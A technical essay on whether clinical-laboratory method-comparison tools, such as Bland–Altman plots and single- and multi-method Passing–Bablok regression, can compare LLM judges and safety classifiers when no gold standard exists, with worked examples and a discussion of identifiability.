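# Comparing several AI graders without a gold standard: can method-comparison regression from clinical chemistry be used on LLM judges and safety classifiers?

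## Comparing measuring methods when none is the reference

In a method comparison, an analyst measures the same samples with two or more methods and works out how closely the results agree. Clinical laboratories do this routinely, for instance before replacing an old instrument with a new one. *Measurement Procedure Comparison in the Clinical Lab*, an overview from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), describes the ideal case as a comparison against an accepted reference procedure that has less uncertainty than the new method. Often no such procedure exists, and the laboratory has to compare two methods that both have errors.

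Developers of AI systems have much the same problem with automated graders. Language models produce far more text than people can read, so developers have other models grade it. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, label or compare outputs. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, uses one to mark exam answers on ten dimensions that add up to 100 points. A safety classifier labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. According to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 also returns the categories of harm involved, and WildGuard, an open moderation model, also marks whether a response is a refusal. The label is usually based on a numeric score. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), for example, uses the probability that a classifier assigns to the output "unsafe" as the classifier's score. Here, "grader" means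 either an LLM judge or a safety classifier.

AI graders are unusual measuring instruments because they are models, which newer versions may replace at any time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the responses fixed and changed only the judge. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairwise comparisons, accuracy rose from 46% with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 62% with the 4-billion-parameter one. Without LLMBar's labels, they could have seen that the two judges disagreed but not which was more accurate.

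Many teams have no gold standard, meaning a reference value that people treat as correct and check other measurements against. For open-ended text, it is doubtful that one exists. In BenGER, three experts marked each answer without seeing the others' marks, and the gap between the highest and lowest mark averaged 23.9 points out of 100. A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans rate the text. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that two panels had rated. One judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers, although each panel's pooled ratings were reliable. Researchers also do not always check the human labels. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found 22 papers that compared a model's measurements with a gold standard, five of which gave no figure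 for how well the human coders agreed with each other.

Without a gold standard, teams check one grader against another. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compared WildGuard's labels with Llama Guard 3's on 200 responses. The labels matched on 186, and the 14 mismatches were split evenly in direction. This is reassuring about how one classifier compares with the other, but it cannot rule out a mistake that both make.

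When neither grader is a gold standard, the measured miss rate depends on which one is treated as the reference. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compared Llama Guard with a judge built on the DeepSeek model, and the two agreed on 361 of 400 responses. With Llama Guard as the reference, the DeepSeek judge missed 26 of 62 unsafe responses, or 42%. With the DeepSeek judge as the reference, Llama Guard missed 13 of 49, or 27%. The 400 pairs of labels give no reason to prefer either grader as the reference.

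### Four questions

Anyone who lays two graders' scores side by side could be asking any of these:

1. Correlation: do the scores rise and fall together?
2. Agreement: do the graders give the same item the same score?
3. Conversion: is there a formula that turns one grader's scores into the other's scale?
4. Accuracy: do the scores match the latent quality of the items, the unobserved property that the graders exist to measure?

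An invented case shows how far apart the answers can lie. Two graders mark five answers out of 100.

| Answer | Grader A | Grader B | Difference (A − B) | Mean of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 35 |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | 70 | 45 | 25 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 65 |

The two graders' scores have a correlation of exactly 1, but the graders agree poorly. With a pass mark of 50, grader A passes four answers and grader B passes one. A's scores can be converted to B's exactly, since B always equals 10 plus half of A. The table doesn't show whether either grader is accurate. A may be right, B may be right, or all five answers may be worthless and both graders may be rewarding their confident tone. The team can calculate correlation, agreement and conversion from the two columns of scores, but measuring accuracy requires true values,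 which it doesn't have.

Two methods can correlate perfectly without agreeing. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, gave the example of skinfold calipers, which measure a double thickness of fat. If the readings are plotted against the same readings halved, the correlation is 1.0, but the two sets of numbers can't be used interchangeably. They added that correlation depends on the range of the samples, so a study that covers a wide range is almost certain to find a high correlation.

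Real graders show the same separation, though less neatly. BenGER's six LLM judges differ in strictness, but when each ranked the same 12 AI systems, the other five judges' rankings correlated with the main judge's at 0.92 to 0.97. That is good enough for a leaderboard but not for deciding whether a particular answer passes. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), experts gave most summaries 5 out of 5 for fluency, so a judge that always answered 5 would have matched their median rating 86% of the time, even though its scores would carry no information. The judges Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 matched the experts' median on 13% and 25% of the summaries, but their scores correlated modestly with the experts', with rank correlations of 0.251 and 0.299.

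Measuring a judge's accuracy requires information from outside the judges' scores. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers that each included a random selection of the ten points on a checklist, often with a sentence on a related matter in place of a missing point. Zhu therefore had a gold standard by construction, because the points in each answer were known. The judge's totals correlated 0.921 with the true totals, but the judge was lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the required points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. A second judge with the same leniency would have agreed well with the first, so comparing the two would not have revealed the leniency.

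### The difference plot

For agreement, Bland and Altman proposed a plot that now usually carries their names. For each item, the analyst takes the difference between the two methods and plots it against their mean. The mean goes on the horizontal axis because it is the best available estimate of the true value, and because a difference is bound to correlate with either of the two numbers that make it up. The analyst then computes the mean difference, which estimates the constant bias between the methods, and the standard deviation of the differences. The limits of agreement are

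mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences,

and about 95% of the differences should fall between them if the differences are roughly normal and their size doesn't depend on the level of the measurement.

Bland and Altman's example compared two meters for peak expiratory flow, the speed at which a person can blow air out, on 17 colleagues and relatives. The correlation was 0.94, the points on an ordinary scatterplot lay close to the line of equality, and the mean difference was −2.1 litres per minute. But the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8, so the limits (they rounded 1.96 to 2) ran from −79.7 to 75.5 litres per minute, which is too wide for clinical use. With so few people, the limits are also imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower one ran from −114.3 to −45.1.

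Bland and Altman left researchers to judge how wide is too wide for the limits of agreement, preferably before collecting the data, and no statistic determines the answer. Their plot still became the standard tool, used in 85% of the agreement studies in a systematic review, *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*.

In the invented table, the mean difference is 20 and the limits of agreement are about 4.5 and 35.5. These limits are a poor summary because the differences increase steadily from 10 to 30 as the mean rises, so the points on the plot form a sloping line. This slope suggests that the graders use scales of different width, and a regression is needed to describe it.

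### Why ordinary least squares misleads

Ordinary least squares fits the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. It treats the horizontal variable as free of error, so the line is too flat when both variables are measurements.

Suppose that grader A's score *x* is the latent quality *T* plus A's own error, meaning error that no other grader shares. Grader B's score *y* is *T* times a true slope, plus B's own error. The least-squares slope is the covariance of *x* and *y* divided by the variance of *x*. The two errors have nothing to do with each other or with *T*, so they drop out of the covariance, but A's error stays in the variance of *x*. Hence, with enough items,

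fitted slope = true slope × signal variance / (signal variance + error variance),

where the signal variance is the variance of *T* and the error variance is that of grader A. B's error makes the line less certain without tilting it. The intuition is that the items with A's highest scores are partly the items on which A happened to err upwards. B does not share that luck, so B's scores for them are less extreme.

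Suppose two graders have identical scales (true slope 1), each with a signal variance of 70 and an error variance of 30. The ratio of signal variance to total variance, which psychometricians call the reliability, is then 0.7. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats values above 0.7 as acceptable for an LLM judge. Regressing B on A gives a slope of 0.70. Regressing A on B also gives 0.70, which becomes 1/0.70, or 1.43, when the line is drawn on the original axes. From the same scores, one analyst would report that B compresses A's scale by 30% and another that B stretches it by 43%, even though the scales are identical.

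The shrinkage also depends on which items the team chose. If the same two graders mark a set with half the spread in quality, the signal variance falls to 17.5 and the fitted slope to 0.37. Zhu found the same dependence in a related statistic. In simulation, the average reliability coefficient of a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied.

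The flattened least-squares line is still the right one for predicting B's score on a new item of the same kind from A's score, but not for describing how the two scales relate.

### Passing–Bablok regression

Errors-in-both-variables regression allows for error in both methods' measurements. One version, Deming regression, requires the ratio of the two error variances as an input. Another, reduced major axis regression, estimates the slope by dividing one method's standard deviation by the other's, which gives the correct slope of 1 in the example above. Dufey (2020) points out in *Derivation of Passing–Bablok regression from Kendall's tau* that a few outliers can badly distort either version.

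Heinrich Passing and Wolfgang Bablok offered a robust alternative in *A new biometrical procedure for testing the equality of measurements* (1983). The procedure starts by calculating the slope of the line through each pair of items, which gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 slopes for *n* items. An older method, Theil–Sen regression, takes the median of these slopes, but like least squares it assumes that the horizontal variable has no error. Passing and Bablok instead moved *K* places up the sorted list from the middle, where *K* is the number of slopes below −1.

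An example with three answers shows what the shift does. Grader A scores them 50, 52 and 70, and grader B scores them 52, 49 and 70. The pairwise slopes are −1.5, 0.9 and 1.17, with a plain median of 0.9. One slope is below −1, so the Passing–Bablok estimate sits one place higher, at 1.17. With the axes swapped, the slopes are −0.67, 0.86 and 1.11. None is below −1, so the estimate is the median, 0.86, which is 1 divided by 1.17 and describes the same line. The plain median is also 0.86 after the swap, but to match its earlier value of 0.9 it would have to be 1.11. The shift removes this inconsistency by effectively treating a slope below −1 as a line tipped slightly past the vertical, and so as very steep instead of very low. The sorted list then starts at −1, the only negative slope that stays the same when the axes are swapped.

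The intercept is the median of *y* minus slope times *x* over all items. Bilic-Zulle (2011), in *Comparison of methods*, interprets an intercept other than 0 as a constant difference between the methods and a slope other than 1 as a proportional difference. Outliers have limited effect because an extreme slope counts no more in a median than a moderate one, and Dufey calculates that the estimate tolerates up to about 29% outlying items. The method assumes a straight-line relation, continuous measurements, and measurement errors whose ratio equals the slope, so that with a slope of 2, the errors in *y* are twice as large as those in *x*.

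*Robust regression techniques for multiple method comparison and transformation* (Dufey, 2024) reports that clinical guidelines recommend the method when robustness matters, such as when there are outliers or curvature near the ends of the range. The standard guideline on the subject, *Measurement Procedure Comparison and Bias Estimation Using Patient Samples* (Budd, 2018), which the US Food and Drug Administration recognises, also includes the method, along with difference plots and Deming regression. That guideline covers numerical results but excludes ordinal ones, which have a meaningful order but not necessarily equal steps, so it would exclude an LLM judge's 1-to-5 ratings. Critics dispute what the usual tests on the fitted line prove, but few people deny that the line describes two fallible methods better than a least-squares line does.

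The regression described so far compares two methods at a time. Dufey's 2024 paper extends it to any number of methods, with slopes that are consistent across all pairs. A team with five LLM judges or three safety classifiers and no gold standard has the same kind of data as a laboratory with several assays, with a result from each instrument for each item but no true values. Can the laboratory's regression assess how well such graders agree, and how much could we learn from the result about whether they are right?

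## How the regression for many methods works

Five LLM judges form ten pairs, so pairwise Passing–Bablok regression would fit ten lines. Multi-method Passing–Bablok regression (mPBR) instead fits a single line in a space with one axis per grader, where each item is a point whose coordinates are its scores from the graders. Dufey derives the method from an older, non-robust one by changing how much weight each item carries (*Robust multiple method comparison and transformation*, 2022, the preprint of the 2024 paper).

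An invented panel of three graders and five items is small enough to follow by hand.

| Item | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 65 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 85 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 105 | 0 |

B always equals 10A + 5. C equals 0.5A + 1 on the first four items, but on item 5 it is 0 instead of 6. Stray zeros like this occur in practice. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a study of how to combine the scores of a judge panel, describes judges whose output is malformed, so the software reading it records a zero on everything. Across the study's 13 judges, this happened on average 3.4% of the time on the HelpSteer 3 benchmark, and the smallest judge reached 33% on the benchmark's multilingual prompts.

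### The model

The score that grader μ gives to item i is

x_iμ = β_μ r_i + α_μ + ε_iμ

Here r_i is the latent quality of item i. The slope β_μ, also called the loading, is how much the grader's score changes when latent quality rises by one unit. The intercept α_μ is a constant that the grader adds to every score, and ε_iμ is the grader's error on item i. If latent quality is measured on A's scale, the slopes in the invented panel are 1, 10 and 0.5, and the intercepts are 0, 5 and 1.

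The model makes four assumptions:

- Each item has one latent value, and every grader responds to that value. If one judge rewards accuracy and another rewards style, there is no single r_i for both to measure.
- The relation is a straight line with a positive slope. Hawkins and Kraker (2026), in *Multiple Instrument Methods Comparison by Precision-weighted Deming Regression*, point out that with several instruments the latent value is hard even to make sense of otherwise. A team that compares a classifier's probability of "unsafe" with a judge's safety rating therefore has to reverse one of the two first.
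- Errors are independent from item to item and from grader to grader. All error is a grader's own error, and the model has no term for shared error.
- The ratio of any two graders' error variances is the same for every item. A confusing item may double the noise, but then it has to double it for every grader.

The graders' errors need not be normally distributed, but on any one item their distributions must have the same shape and may differ only in scale.

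### One scale for all the graders

Dividing each grader's scores by its slope puts them all on the scale of latent quality. With b_μ = 1/β_μ, the rescaled score is

y_iμ = b_μ x_iμ = r_i + a_μ + b_μ ε_iμ

where a_μ = b_μ α_μ is the rescaled intercept. The factors for the invented panel are 1, 0.1 and 2, so item 1's scores of 2, 25 and 2 become 2, 2.5 and 4. Only the intercepts still keep these three numbers apart. Without intercepts or errors, an item's rescaled scores would all be equal, and every item would lie on the space diagonal, the line on which all coordinates are the same.

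The model so far doesn't determine the error ratios. Dufey fixes them by keeping the assumption from the two-method case that each grader's error is proportional to its slope. This holds automatically for two graders that differ only in that one marks out of 10 and the other out of 100. Under this assumption, all the graders have errors of the same size after rescaling, and the points scatter evenly around the diagonal in every direction. If one grader is noisier than the others for its scale, the scatter is uneven and the fitted slopes shift.

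The analyst doesn't know the slopes, so has to look for the factors b that bring the middle of the cloud onto the diagonal. Multiplying every factor by the same number only changes the unit of latent quality, so the analyst can set one grader's factor to 1. That leaves N − 1 factors to estimate for N graders.

### From distances to angles

Everything now depends on what counts as the middle of the cloud. Suppose for the moment that the intercepts are zero, so that the line passes through the origin. Reduced major axis regression uses the major axis, which is the line with the smallest sum of squared distances to the points. Write m_i for the panel mean, the average of item i's rescaled scores. The major axis coincides with the diagonal when, for every grader μ,

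Σ_i m_i (y_iμ − m_i) = 0

(Dufey's version also gives noisier items less weight, but mPBR drops this refinement.) The bracketed term is the grader's deviation from the panel mean, and the equation multiplies it by m_i, the item's position along the line. A deviation of 3 therefore counts for 30 on an item with a panel mean of 10, but for 3 on an item with a panel mean of 1. The equation also doesn't limit the size of the deviation, so one extreme score on a high-quality item can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones.

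In the invented panel, the reduced major axis slope (the ratio of standard deviations) for C against A is about 0.61, although four of the five items lie exactly on a line with slope 0.5. The slope would also have the wrong sign, because the single zero lowers the correlation between A and C to −0.16 and the slope conventionally takes the sign of the correlation.

For mPBR, Dufey replaces the major axis with the spherical median axis, the line through the origin with the smallest total angle to all the data points. The idea comes from directional statistics, which deals with directions such as wind bearings. Dufey compares the analyst to a stargazer who looks for the centre of a constellation and sees the direction of each star but not its distance. The spherical median axis coincides with the diagonal when, for every grader μ,

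Σ_i sgn(m_i) (y_iμ − m_i) / L_i = 0

where L_i is the length of item i's deviations taken together, the square root of Σ_μ (y_iμ − m_i)². Two things have changed from the earlier equation. Only the sign of the panel mean remains, +1 or −1, because a line runs both ways from the origin and a point on the far side counts as its mirror image. Dividing by L_i also shrinks every item's deviations to a total length of 1. An item can pull the line in some direction, but it can't pull harder than any other item.

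In the usual form of the spherical median axis, the analyst rescales the scores by known error sizes and then searches for the axis. This gives a robust counterpart of Deming regression, but Dufey warns that its slopes are biased unless the errors follow a suitable distribution, perhaps only the normal. If the analyst instead sets the errors proportional to the slopes, the axis has to be the diagonal, and the analyst searches for the rescaling that puts it there.

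### The estimating equation

Real graders have intercepts, and mPBR removes them by comparing items in pairs. If a grader adds 5 to every score, the 5 drops out of the difference between two scores. For a pair J, made up of items i and j, let

d_Jμ = b_μ (x_jμ − x_iμ)

be the difference between the two items according to grader μ, on the common scale. Let m_J be the average of these differences over the graders, and let L_J be the square root of Σ_μ (d_Jμ − m_J)². The mPBR factors are those for which, for every grader μ,

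Σ_J sgn(m_J) (d_Jμ − m_J) / L_J = 0

with the sum running over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of the n items. In words, the analyst asks of each pair how far apart the panel as a whole places the two items, and which graders place them further apart or closer together than that. The factors are right when no grader stretches or compresses the differences on balance, with every pair counting equally. For any one pair the deviations add up to zero across the graders, so only N − 1 of the N equations are independent, which matches the number of unknown factors.

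With two graders, the equation reduces to ordinary Passing–Bablok regression. The two deviations are equal and opposite, so dividing by L_J leaves only their signs. For each pair, the signs depend on whether the absolute value of its slope is above or below b₁/b₂, the slope of grader 2 against grader 1. The pairs above and below balance when b₁/b₂ is the median of the absolute pairwise slopes. As Dufey showed in 2020, this median is also the version that Bablok, Passing and colleagues proposed in 1988 for methods on very different scales, and the shifted median of 1983 approximates it when the slope is near 1.

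For C against A, the six pairs among the first four items all have a slope of 0.5. The four pairs that include item 5 have slopes of −0.25, −0.5, −1 and −2.5. In order, the absolute values of the ten slopes are 0.25, 0.5 seven times, 1 and 2.5. Their median is still 0.5, so the stray zero changes four slopes but not the estimate.

Fitting all three graders together gives the same result. With slopes of 1, 10 and 0.5, the six pairs among the first four items lie on the diagonal. There are ten pairs in all, so tilting the line away from the diagonal would add more to the total angle from these six than it could remove from the other four.

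### Finding the factors

The factors appear inside L_J and inside the sign, so the equation has no direct solution. Dufey solves it by repeated reweighting:

1. Choose starting factors.
2. Give each pair the weight w_J = sgn(m_J) / L_J, calculated with the current factors.
3. Hold the weights fixed and solve the equation, which is now linear, for new factors.
4. Return to step 2 until the factors stop changing.

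Step 3 is simple. With fixed weights, the equation requires b_μ Σ_J w_J (x_jμ − x_iμ) to be the same for every grader. Each grader's new slope is therefore proportional to Σ_J w_J (x_jμ − x_iμ), the weighted sum of its own raw differences.

The starting values can matter. Dufey mentions starting every factor at 1 as a possibility. In the invented panel, this fails at the first step, giving C a slightly negative slope, because B's large numbers dominate the unscaled differences and the weights mostly reflect B. Starting from the ratios of standard deviations works much better. C's slope relative to A starts at 0.61, then moves to 0.47 and 0.4998 in two steps.

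A pair that lies exactly on the diagonal has L_J = 0 and would get an infinite weight. For a related median, Acharya and colleagues replace any distance below a small threshold with the threshold itself, and the same fix works here. A pair of items with identical scores from every grader contains no information about slopes, so it drops out. Partial ties are more harmful. *Equivariant Passing–Bablok regression in quasilinear time* (Raymaekers and Dufey, 2022) shows for two methods that a pair tied only on the horizontal axis pushes the slope up and a pair tied only on the vertical axis pushes it down.

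### The intercepts

Once the factors are known, the analyst estimates the intercepts from the individual items. For each item, the analyst subtracts the panel mean from the rescaled scores, which leaves one deviation per grader. Without errors, each grader's deviation would be the same for every item and would equal that grader's rescaled intercept a_μ. Dufey defines these intercepts so that they add up to zero. With errors, the deviations vary between items. Dufey therefore treats each item's set of deviations as a point and takes the spatial median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the items' points.

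Fermat posed this problem for three points in a plane in the seventeenth century. *The Fermat-Torricelli Problem in the Light of Convex Analysis* (Nam, 2013) sets out the standard solution, an algorithm that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937. At the minimum, the unit vectors pointing from the median to the data points sum to zero. Rearranging that condition gives the median as an average of the points, each weighted by 1 divided by its distance from the median. Since the distances depend on the median, the analyst again starts with a guess and repeats the calculation.

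Dufey's preprint has a misprint at this step. It gives each item's weight as the distance itself, v_i = |P(â − X_i b̂)|, where the expression between the bars is the gap between the current intercepts and item i's deviations. The correct weight is the reciprocal:

v_i = 1 / |P(â − X_i b̂)|

Code that follows the printed version gives outliers more weight instead of less. In the invented panel, the first four items have identical deviations and item 5 is far from them. The plain average, which is the starting point, gives C an intercept of −0.2 relative to A. With the printed weights, the intercept then alternates between −2 and −0.2 forever. With the reciprocal weights, it moves to 0.65, 0.91 and 0.98, approaching the correct value of 1.

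Here the spatial median coincides with the four identical points. Nam proves that a data point is the spatial median when the sum of the unit vectors from it to all the other points has length at most 1. When several points coincide, the limit is the number of coinciding points. In this example the limit is 4, and the one outlier contributes a single unit vector, so the sum has length 1 and the condition is met.

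The analyst can now convert any grader's scores to any other grader's scale. The slope of B against A is b_A/b_B, or 1/0.1 = 10, and the intercept is (a_B − a_A)/b_B, or (−0.33 + 0.83)/0.1 = 5. Dufey also sketches a formula for filling in a missing score from the other graders' scores. If the team had recorded C's failure on item 5 as missing instead of as 0, the formula would have returned 6, the score that C's line predicts. However, the preprint's implementation needs a score from every grader on every item.

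### Compatibility

Separate pairwise fits can contradict one another. Suppose three items get scores of 1, 2 and 4 from one grader, 2, 4 and 3 from a second, and 1, 2 and 3 from a third. The median absolute slope is 0.5 from the first grader to the second and 1 from the second to the third. Multiplying these gives 0.5 from the first to the third, but the direct comparison gives 0.67. Converting the first grader's scores to the third's scale through the second would therefore give different results from converting them directly, and the three fits give no basis for choosing between the two methods.

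In mPBR the slopes are compatible, meaning that

slope (1→3) = slope (1→2) × slope (2→3)

for any three graders. This follows from the construction. Every slope is a ratio of two numbers from a single list of factors, so in the product (b₁/b₂) × (b₂/b₃) the middle factor cancels. Reduced major axis regression for many methods has the same property but lacks the robustness.

Compatibility makes the results shorter to report and easier to analyse. Five judges need four free slopes instead of ten separately fitted ones, and ten judges need nine instead of 45. A team could run two models with three prompts each as six graders, then estimate how much of the variation in the factors comes from the model and how much from the prompt. Dufey does this with laboratory instruments and ways of preparing samples. Compatibility does not show that the graders measure the same thing, because mPBR would impose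 it on any set of scores. Large contradictions between separate pairwise fits can mean that one line does not describe the panel well, and a team that runs only mPBR won't see them.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Most of the theory covers only two methods. For three or more, Dufey writes that most of the formal properties are still "educated guesses".

| Property | Two methods | Three or more methods |
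|---|---|---|
| Consistency (the estimate approaches the true slope as items accumulate) | Shown, if errors are proportional to slopes | Conjectured |
| Bias in small samples | None in the logarithm of the slope | Conjectured to be the same |
| Share of outlying items tolerated | About 29% | Conjectured to be the same |
| Efficiency with normal data, against reduced major axis regression | About 91% | Unknown |
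| Computing time for n items | Proportional to n log n | Proportional to n² |

The argument for consistency uses symmetry. If the rescaled errors all have the same distribution, exchanging two graders changes nothing, so every grader must have the same expected total in the estimating equation. The totals sum to zero, so each has an expected value of zero at the true slopes. This is a good reason to expect the method to work, but a full proof would also have to rule out other solutions and show that the estimates converge to the right one. Dufey leaves this open.

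The result on bias applies to the logarithms of the slopes because slopes are ratios. With two methods, an estimate 25% above the true slope is as likely as one 20% below it, since 1.25 and 0.8 are reciprocals. The average of many estimated slopes is therefore slightly too high, but the average of their logarithms matches the logarithm of the true slope.

The 29% limit comes from counting pairs of items. If a fraction f of the items are outliers, about (1 − f)² of the pairs contain no outlier. This share falls to one half when f = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. Beyond that, most pairs include an outlier, and these pairs can control the slope estimates. In the invented panel, one outlier among the five items leaves six of the ten pairs unaffected, but two outliers leave only three. The spatial median can withstand outliers in nearly half the points, so the slopes fail at a lower share of outliers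 than the intercepts do.

With a large panel, the limit is easier to exceed than it seems, because a single bad score makes the whole item an outlier. If each of five graders fails independently on a random 7% of the items, about 30% of the items contain at least one failure, which is already past the limit. The limit describes the worst case, in which the bad items all shift the fit in the same direction, and failures by different graders partly cancel out. But one judge that returned zeros a third of the time, as the smallest judge in the study by Acharya and colleagues did on multilingual prompts, would come close to that worst case.

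An efficiency of 91% means that Passing–Bablok regression needs about 10% more items than reduced major axis regression to reach the same precision on clean, normal data, which is a small increase for the protection it provides. The spherical median axis itself has an efficiency of π/4, or 79%, but this figure doesn't apply to mPBR because its factors solve an equation instead of minimising a fixed sum.

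Hawkins and Kraker offer a parametric alternative for laboratories willing to assume normal errors. They estimate a separate noise level for each instrument, whereas Dufey ties the noise to the slope. Their likelihood becomes infinite if any instrument's noise level falls to zero, so they refine the noise estimates only once. They recommend the multi-method Passing–Bablok approach for data that don't fit their model.

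Computing time grows quickly with the number of items because the algorithm goes through every pair of items at each step. There are 499,500 pairs for 1,000 items and about 50 million for 10,000. Bootstrapping, which Dufey recommends for confidence intervals, repeats the entire fit on hundreds or thousands of random resamples of the items. For two methods, Raymaekers and Dufey avoid listing the pairs by using a sorting routine to count how many slopes fall within an interval, then narrowing the interval around the median. Dufey's preprint mentions no published equivalent for three or more graders. The plain algorithm is still manageable for a few thousand items and a handful of graders.

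### The residual plot

After fitting the line, the analyst checks it with a many-method version of the Bland–Altman plot. For each grader and each item, the residual is

y_iμ − m_i − a_μ

which is the rescaled score minus the panel mean and minus the grader's intercept. The residual plot shows these values on the vertical axis against the panel mean on the horizontal axis, in one panel for each grader or with one symbol for each. With two graders it is a Bland–Altman plot of the rescaled scores, centred on zero, with half the difference on the vertical axis. Five graders would need ten Bland–Altman plots but only one residual plot.

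The rescaling has already removed differences in slope and intercept, so each grader's points should form a flat band around zero. A bend in one grader's band suggests that its relation to the others is not a straight line. If all the bands widen together towards higher scores, the errors grow with the level, which the model allows. A band that is wider for one grader than for the rest contradicts the assumption that errors are proportional to slopes.

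The plot understates such contrasts because every grader contributes to the mean it is measured against. If three graders have correct slopes and one has errors twice as large as the other two on the common scale, its band is only 1.4 times as wide as theirs, because some of its noise enters their residuals through the panel mean. Hawkins and Kraker found the same shrinkage in their first-round estimates of noise, which is why they include a refinement step.

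For the invented panel, with slopes of 1, 10 and 0.5, the calculation looks like this:

| Item | A rescaled | B rescaled | C rescaled | Panel mean | Residual A | Residual B | Residual C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 8 | 6.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.5 | 10 | 8.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 10.5 | 0 | 6.83 | 4 | 4 | −8 |

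Item 5 stands out, but not only because of C's residual. C's rescaled score is 12 too low, which lowers the panel mean by 4, so C appears only 8 too low, and A and B appear 4 too high even though neither made a mistake. The lower mean also puts the item level with item 3 on the horizontal axis, although A and B both rate it the best of the five. The fitted line is robust to the bad score, but the panel mean is an ordinary average, so the bad score shifts it.

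The residuals for an item add up to zero, so one bad score affects every grader's residual for that item. Hawkins and Kraker therefore test each sample's residuals jointly. In a simulation with four instruments and 120 samples, they altered one reading in each of two samples, and the test flagged both samples. In the first, the altered instrument had a residual of 5.7 standard deviations and the others had residuals between −0.5 and −2.2. In the second, the altered instrument had a residual of −5.0, but an unaltered instrument had one of 3.9, so an analyst looking at each residual separately might have concluded that both readings were wrong.

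The largest residual also doesn't always belong to the grader that made the mistake. Suppose C is right about item 5, and A and B both rate it 12 units too high on the common scale because the same flaw in the text misleads them. The panel mean is then 8 too high, and the residuals are again 4, 4 and −8. All fifteen scores are the same in the two cases, so the analyst has to read item 5 to find out whether C is wrong or A and B are.

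## What can be known from the graders' scores alone

Grading more items resolves some ambiguities like the one over item 5, but not others. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, call two accounts of how the data arose equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed values. If two equivalent accounts give different values for a slope, no method can determine from the scores which value is right, however many items the team grades.

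### Two graders: a wider scale or more noise

Suppose two graders use the same scale, so that both true slopes are 1, and latent quality has a variance of 1. Grader A has an error variance of 0.1 and grader B has an error variance of 0.9. With enough items, the team will find a variance of 1.1 for A's scores, a variance of 1.9 for B's, and a covariance of 1 between them. Reduced major axis regression divides B's standard deviation by A's and gives B a slope of √(1.9/1.1), or about 1.31. The team would report that B's scale is 31% wider than A's, but the difference comes entirely from B's larger error variance.

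If the scores are normally distributed, Passing–Bablok regression gives the same slope, the ratio of the standard deviations. Its slope *b* is the median absolute slope between pairs of items, so half the pairs are steeper than *b*. A pair is steeper than *b* when (difference in B) + *b* × (difference in A) and (difference in B) − *b* × (difference in A) have the same sign. For normal scores, the signs match half the time exactly when the two quantities are uncorrelated, which happens when B's variance equals *b*² times A's variance. The method's robustness to outliers doesn't help here, because the data contain no outliers.

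A better formula would not help either, because the four rows below are different, complete descriptions of the two graders that all produce the same variances and covariance.

| True slope of B against A | Variance of quality | A's error variance | B's error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1.31 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 1.90 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0 |

A bivariate normal distribution is fully described by its means, variances and covariance, so the four accounts are equivalent. Reiersol's *Identifiability of a Linear Relation between Variables Which Are Subject to Error* (1950) worked out exactly when such a slope is identifiable. *Estimating a bivariate linear relationship* (2012) explains the normal case by counting. The model has six unknowns (slope, intercept, the mean and variance of quality, and two error variances), but the data supply only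 two means, two variances and a covariance.

The scores do limit the possible slopes. A slope below 0.91 would require a negative error variance for A, and a slope above 1.90 would require one for B. These limits are the slopes of the two least-squares lines, B on A and A on B, and they equal the ratio of standard deviations multiplied by the correlation *r* and divided by *r*, respectively. The range is wide here because *r* is 0.69. With a correlation of 0.95, every possible slope would be within about 5% of the ratio. Dufey therefore warns that a wrong assumption about the error variances matters more when the correlation is lower. Even these limits depend on the two graders' errors being independent. If the errors may be correlated, Koopmans and Reiersol's argument shows that any slope fits normal data if the variance of quality is small enough.

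To get a single answer, the analyst has to add an assumption, and the choice differs between fields. Passing–Bablok regression estimates the scale by assuming that errors are proportional to slopes, which is true only of the third row of the table. In 1948 the statistician Frank Grubbs instead assumed that both instruments have a slope of 1 and estimated the errors. Each instrument's error variance is then its own variance minus the covariance, which gives 0.1 and 0.9, the second row. *Estimation of Precision of Measurement and Product Variability* (O'Bryon, 1977) describes Grubbs's estimators in a manual for a US Army computer program, written for cases such as destructive tests, where nobody can repeat a measurement. Koopmans and Reiersol thought that such assumptions should come from knowledge of the subject, not from a wish to make the quantity of interest identifiable. For two LLM judges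 with different prompts, it is hard to see what prior knowledge would favour either assumption.

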